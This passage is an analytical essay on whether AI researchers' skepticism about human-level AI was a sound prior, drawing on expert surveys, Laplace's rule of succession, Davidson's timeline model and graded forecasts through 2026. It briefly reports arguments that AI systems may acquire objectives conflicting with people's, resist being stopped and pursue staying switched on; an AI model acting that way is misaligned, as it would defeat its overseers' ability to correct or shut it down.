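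Doubt about current methods is also common among people early in their careers. The academics in Field's survey had a median of about five years' professional experience. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average rating of 2.40 to the statement that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Field's demanding definition of AGI probably made people more doubtful. But most of these academics had worked only during the deep-learning boom, so their doubt can't have come from living through an AI winter.

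Researchers can think that the field needs new methods without thinking that human-level AI is far off, since someone may find those methods soon. Their view implies even less about whether AI is safe. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a page of short posts, reports that 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that a smaller but notable group would halt AGI research until people could fully control the systems.

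Seven people served on both the 2009 panel and the panel behind the 2025 study: Dietterich, Etzioni, Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Bart Selman, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe. The 2009 panel advised reassuring the public about loss of control. The 2025 report's chapter on ethics and safety argues that AI systems are very likely to end up with objectives that conflict with people's, and that people would be unable to stop them. As the seven aged sixteen years, the AAAI's published position moved toward greater concern. However, Vincent Conitzer and Russell chaired that chapter, and neither had been on the 2009 panel, so the change may owe more to who wrote the chapter than to any change of mind among the seven.

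Conitzer and Russell also repeat Conitzer's earlier explanation that researchers learned from the AI winters to avoid speculating about the future, so their chapter does not independently support the generational account. They add that a good number of leading academics have recently broken this norm by signing public statements about AI's dangers.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Knowledge of the arguments might explain more of the difference between groups than age does. Field asked his 111 respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew this idea better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Another was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems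 more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

A correlation of −0.23 is weak. Squared, it shows that familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers, and a small group of safety researchers may produce much of that. They made up only 9% of the sample, but their average agreement that risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These averages imply a correlation of about 0.4 between being a safety researcher and disagreeing, which is stronger than the correlation for knowing the term.

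The direction of causation is also uncertain. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who already worry are more likely to read about it. Field partly tested this by giving respondents one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the changes were too small to show that the passages had an effect. Changing someone's mind may take more than five minutes of reading, but the result gives little support to the idea that skeptics are unworried only because they haven't heard the arguments.

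Unfamiliarity with AI risk concepts is also widespread among researchers who never worked through an AI winter. Seventy percent of the academics in Field's study had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Most of these academics entered the field too recently to have avoided the subject during a winter.

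## Was distrust of AI claims a reasonable prior, and should it have lasted?

A researcher's distrust of AI claims may have come from an AI winter and still have been sound, depending on what the researcher could have known at the time. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing new evidence. In 2011, a veteran's prior about human-level AI had to rest mainly on half a century of forecasts and their outcomes. That record was a good reason to doubt that human-level AI was close, a much weaker reason to dismiss the possibility, and no reason to think such AI would be safe.

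### Forecasts before 2012

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations", as Thomas Haigh quotes him in Communications of the ACM. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to design its own successors would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he guessed that a machine far beyond human intelligence would arrive in about 1994, sixteen years later than his earlier date.

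Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the predictions to their original sources in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and concluded that later writers had exaggerated some of this optimism. The most extreme prediction, that human-level AI was "three to eight years" away, comes from a 1970 Life magazine article that attributed it to Marvin Minsky. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was careless, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

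Simon's most famous prediction was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But he went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting human-level AI. This context qualifies Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one, which was wrong.

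Cautious researchers left fewer quotations, because most early AI papers made no dated predictions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that simulating the brain with networks of artificial neurons had a "long-range future". He expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in brain research. His forecast was excellent, but hardly anyone repeats it. Many respondents to Donald Michie's 1972 poll were cautious too.

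After about 1973, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems that businesses could use. Someone who watched that boom collapse saw a forecast about software products fail, rather than a second generation of researchers failing to build the thinking machines they had promised.

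*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the most-cited review of past AI forecasts, analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. It found that experts and non-experts alike most often placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, and concluded that the experts had no special skill. However, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this comparison relied on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded how people had reached their forecasts, but it had been used to identify who was an expert.

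Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by type of forecaster, though he warned that the data were sparse. The old joke that AI is always twenty years away fits futurists and people trying to build AGI better than it fits other AI researchers. Human-level AI was 10 to 25 years away in 54% of forecasts from people trying to build AGI and 47% of those from futurists, but only 27% of those from other AI researchers. Another 23% of the other researchers' forecasts put it more than 75 years away.

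### What sixty years of failure can show

Until human-level AI is built, every forecast that it will arrive by a certain year fails once that year passes, however sensible the person who made it. The database had 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed. All 15 failed because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so they were not 15 separate pieces of evidence against AI. It makes more sense to count how long people had been trying to build it.

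The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of problem. Treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and begin by regarding every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After n years of failure, the probability that the next year also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability that the next m years all fail is then

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

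because the terms in between cancel. The probability of at least one success within m years is whatever is left over:

m/(n + m + 1).

By 2016, 60 years had passed since the Dartmouth workshop without human-level AI. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 25/86, or 29%, chance of achieving it within another 25 years. By this estimate, a skeptic who said "probably more than 25 years" in 2016 was reasonable, and most of the AAAI Fellows who answered Oren Etzioni's poll that year gave that timeline for superintelligence. But the same rule gives a 45% chance within 50 years and a 58% chance by 2100, so it does not support the quarter of respondents who answered "never".

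Laplace's rule has a serious flaw here. It implies that in 1956 human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 96% chance within 25 years. Even in 1960, the rule would have given Simon's 25 years an 83% chance. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced the starting assumption with one that allows for the problem being hard. Suppose a person in 1956 thinks the first year has a 1 in X chance of success. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, the chance of success within m years, after n years of failure, becomes

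m/(n + m + X − 1).

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson thinks X should be between 100 and 1,000, based on how long other ambitious technologies have taken, and often uses 300. The table applies the formula to four dates.

| Chance of human-level AI within 25 years, as judged in | Laplace (X = 2) | X = 100 | X = 300 | X = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 96% | 20% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
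| 1973 | 58% | 18% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| 1987 | 44% | 16% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| 2016 | 29% | 14% | 6.5% | 2.3% |

If someone in 1956 thought the field needed 300 years for an even chance of success (X = 300), sixty years of failure would lower their estimate by only about one percentage point. If they gave a 6.5% chance in 2016, nearly all of their doubt came from having judged the problem hard at the start. Failure should most change the estimates of people who expected quick success. It could rationally make an optimist like Simon a moderate skeptic, but it could not lead anyone to rule out human-level AI. To reach a 0.1% chance in 2016, X would have to be about 25,000, and Davidson finds it hard to justify any figure above 3,000.

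Davidson's own estimates are somewhat higher than the simplest model implies. That model, which counts each calendar year as a trial, gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, judged from the end of 2020. The central figure rises to 8% if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, and to 15% if it is an increase in computing power, because both quantities were growing fast and the years up to 2036 would contain many trials. Combining the versions, Davidson estimated about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100.

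According to a comment accompanying *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model on the forum LessWrong, AI research had no clear-cut "first trial", so giving one a probability is meaningless. Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way to construct a probability distribution over how much effort AGI might take, and admits that the choice of distribution is highly subjective. If the objection is right, it also counts against skeptics, because they need a similar assumption to infer a low probability from past failures.

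### Objections to the record of failure

Two busts are a very small sample. Laplace's rule can also be applied to booms, and after two that both ended in collapse, it gives a 3/4 chance that the next one will too. If the 1970s were not a real winter, as Haigh argues, there has been only one collapse, and the chance drops to 2/3. Either figure is high enough to justify a veteran warning colleagues about their grants, but both are far from certainty. Both are also about funding, which can collapse for reasons unrelated to whether the technology works, such as the limits Congress put on military research in the 1970s.

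A skeptic can answer that the technology disappointed as well. Haigh points out that in the same years people made wildly optimistic forecasts about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer, and that those fields eventually surpassed them. AI's founders did not achieve what they had promised with their methods. Veterans who compared AI with the rest of computer science therefore had better evidence for their distrust than those who only remembered losing grants.

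The weakness of early computers is a better reason to discount the failures. If human-level AI needs something like the computing power of a brain, the attempts of the 1960s are weak evidence that the problem is hard in other ways, because they would have failed regardless. In one version of his estimate, Davidson allows for this by starting the count of failures in 2000 instead of 1956. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rises to 28%, assuming an optimistic first-trial probability and using computing power to measure effort.

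Before 2012, though, nobody had shown that more computing power would be enough. Shannon wrote in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, researchers would not know "how to connect them up to simulate a brain". Armstrong and Sotala made the same point about forecasts that inferred human-level AI from faster chips. Such forecasts hold only if no new ideas are needed, and forecasters often didn't justify that assumption. A veteran who heard Moravec's argument in 1988 could reasonably have given it some weight without accepting his dates.

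The record also provides no evidence about danger, because human-level AI had never arrived and no forecast of its effects had been tested. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited AI authors gave an average 8% chance of existential catastrophe, assuming human-level AI would exist. Multiplying this by Laplace's 29% chance of arrival within 25 years of 2016 gives a rough 2.3% chance that catastrophic AI would arrive in that time. Using the 6.5% from the Davidson model instead gives 0.5%, or about one in 190, which is still much higher than some risks people insure their houses against.

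The same survey suggests that eminent researchers were less skeptical than a simple count of AI's past failures would have made them. In 2013 the most-cited authors' median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. Laplace's rule gives only a 39% chance of arrival by that year, and the Davidson model with X at 300 gives 9%.

### How far the prior should have moved after 2012

Davidson asks readers to imagine someone who has been isolated since 1956, hearing only how much effort people were putting into AI and that they had not yet succeeded. This is a good way to set a prior, but working researchers should not keep forecasting this way, since they can also see what the programs do.

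New evidence should multiply the odds. Suppose that what happened in AI between 2012 and 2026 was ten times likelier if human-level AI was within 25 years than if it was further away. The factor of ten is invented, but it shows how much depends on the starting point:

| Starting probability | Odds before | Odds after | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% (Laplace) | 25 to 61 | 250 to 61 | 80% |
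| 6.5% (Davidson model, X = 300) | 25 to 359 | 250 to 359 | 41% |
| 0.1% (near-dismissal) | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | 1% |

A person who initially gave AI claims a probability near zero can update correctly on the evidence and still end up near zero. The same evidence should have changed the minds of people with defensible priors considerably.

Those changes did not all have to come at once. Around 2012, deep learning mostly brought better image recognition, and then better Go programs. Veterans had seen special-purpose methods master single tasks before, so it was reasonable for a skeptic to barely change their mind in 2016.

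Earlier AI systems were narrow, but a single language model could write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* compared the experts' dates for particular milestones with what happened over about five years. Text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly. Some of the unexpectedly fast progress was therefore in general abilities that earlier AI had lacked, which should have considerably weakened doubts based on narrowness.

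By 2026, the strongest evidence came from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the caliber of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Armstrong and Sotala had noted in 2012 that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved, because insight is so hard to foresee.

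The median answer in the 2024 survey now looks about 28 years too late. Judging by similar earlier surveys, probably few of the respondents were veterans, so excessive caution about AI was common among people who had never worked through a bust.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Muehlhauser found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that long-range predictions are usually too vague to score. Rodney Brooks is an exception. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" or "by" a given year, and that a few would not happen in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050.

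In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been, if anything, "a little too optimistic". In a mid-2026 update, he settled seven more ahead of time, which left 19 open. Two of the seven concerned robots. He had predicted that no robot able to give elderly people physical help with several tasks would be in use before 2028, and neither would one able to carry a package from a van into a house. By the middle of 2026, he had not seen a convincing demonstration of either.

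This is a good record, but "no earlier than" is a lenient standard. "Not before 2028" comes true whether the robot arrives in 2028 or 2128. Brooks openly acknowledges this. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he still expects to mark them "not wrong". He has also added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what companies promised, such as driverless taxis that rely on remote human helpers. The distinction is fair in that case, but a less careful forecaster could use it to excuse almost any wrong prediction.

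Brooks did worse on AI itself. He predicted that a new "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. He admits that he had no idea what it would be, and at the start of 2023 he still thought it might combine neural networks with symbolic rules. But his own description of language models makes clear that they are deep learning with many more layers and vastly more data. He was right about the timing but wrong to expect the advance to come from something beyond deep learning.

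Brooks missed something similar in rocketry. He discounted what the head of SpaceX said about its next rocket, and he was right to, since even his own cautious dates proved too early. But he made no prediction about the company's existing Falcon 9, which launched 46 times in its first eight years and reached a total of 582 launches eight years later. Discounting promises protects a forecaster from hype, but it doesn't help them notice a success that nobody was promoting or that came from an unfashionable approach.

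### Bold forecasts since 2025

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts. He found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

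AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent, is a good test of bold forecasting. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress through 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

The table gives some individual results. FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI agent can fix bugs in real software. The three-hour tasks are software jobs that would take a human professional that long.

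| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| Most forecasters: AI agents succeed at three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | They did by April | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
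| AI 2027: the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| AI 2027: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Most forecasters: no large effect on national income or employment by now | None so far | About right |

Todd's conclusion holds for most of these measures, but not all. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, but so was that of a separate survey, whose participants predicted 88% by the end of 2025. The best score was 81%. The forecast about the economy also fits Brooks's longstanding argument that a technology can improve much faster than businesses can adopt it.

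The most famous claims have done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI, had settled five of its twelve predictions by August 2026. Only one had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Both scorecards can be right, because the loudest claims get attention for being extreme, and many of them will fail even when the typical forecaster is too cautious.

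A veteran's habit of discounting what company leaders say is therefore still useful, but the discount should now be small. If AI 2027 put an event a year away and progress ran at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace, the event would take 16 to 18 months. Todd similarly suggests expecting what AI company leaders promise in six months to take six to 18 months. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do every job in an organization in less than 25 years, and 66 years later they still cannot. Someone who discounts modern forecasts as heavily as they learned to discount Simon's will expect advances much too late.

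### A bust without a technical failure

AI funding could still collapse. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) lists a possible stock-market bubble and AI companies' increasingly complex and opaque debt among the threats from AI, according to Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*. The Bank also questioned how much and how soon AI would raise productivity, and whether companies could make money from it.

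These doubts are about whether revenue will arrive in time to repay the debt. Models could keep improving while lenders lose their money. Technical progress can even cause a bust, as it did when better workstations ruined the Lisp-machine companies. Cheap models could similarly ruin a company that had borrowed heavily to build expensive ones.

Veterans who predict a crash may thus be right that investors will lose money but wrong about what the technology can do. A crash would probably slow research, since large models are expensive to train and run, and that would be a reason to push timelines back somewhat. But it would not show that the mathematical results of 2026 were hype. It would help if anyone predicting a bust said in advance whether they expect investors to lose money, progress to stop, or both.

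### Does a belief's origin count against it?

Suppose a veteran's doubt began with the collapse of an expert-systems company. Rejecting it for that reason alone would be a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy, because a belief can have an accidental origin and still be true. The origin is still relevant, so it helps to ask whether the person's experience would have been different if the belief had been false.

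A veteran's distrust of AI claims in 1990 was partly reasonable. People in the field had seen expert systems struggle with changing facts and fail to spread easily from one task to another. That was good evidence about those methods, but much weaker evidence about large neural networks, which nobody could yet build. A veteran who kept citing 1987 against every later method was applying the lesson to methods it did not cover.

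Brooks respected that limit when he considered forecasting the price of Bitcoin. At the end of 2017, it was trading at around $13,000, which he thought was insane. He almost published a prediction about when it would fall to $200, but held back because he had no expertise in the subject and because a market that already made no sense to him might continue to make no sense. By contrast, he bases his estimates of how fast technologies spread on the 42 years he had spent watching AI and robotics by 2018. He disliked hype in both cases, but he knew enough to make a forecast only in the second.

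People whose confidence comes from a decade of success face the same question. A researcher who started in 2012 has seen larger networks do better year after year, but would have seen the same thing if progress were going to stall in 2028. The experience is strong evidence that the methods have worked so far, but weak evidence about when they will stop. If researchers learn from their own careers as investors seem to, veterans and newer researchers are both extrapolating from the years they happened to work in.

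Geoffrey Hinton, a veteran AI researcher, also made a confident prediction that failed. When deep learning was succeeding at image recognition, he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger counts his prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 as a miss, and Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted his predictions about jobs were wrong. Few people would say that this discredits everything he believes about AI, and a skeptic's failed dismissal shouldn't discredit everything the skeptic believes either.

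A forecast that turned out wrong may still have been reasonable. In early 2025 Todd could see that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he couldn't tell whether that would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they turned out too low. It is hard to see what better information he could have used, and by the end of 2025 he had adjusted.

Todd's forecast for mathematics is harder to excuse. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". Still, events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen, so a single surprise isn't enough to show that his forecast was unreasonable. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made one of the few forecasts that anticipated such progress, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no number, but his phrase left little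 room for being wrong. If it meant one chance in a thousand, the result counts 70 times as heavily against him as against Todd.

Hindsight makes these judgments unreliable, because they depend on when they are made. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for the RAND Corporation arguing that the AI methods of the day would not lead to human-like intelligence. Most AI researchers ignored it. In 2016 Muehlhauser found it largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant one programmed with the rules and symbols of the 1960s. A reader in 2026 will think him refuted if they take the wording literally, but right if they take him to mean the methods of his time. Muehlhauser guessed that the report would have been persuasive in 1965, but admitted that nobody who knows what happened in the next fifty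 years can read it as people did then.
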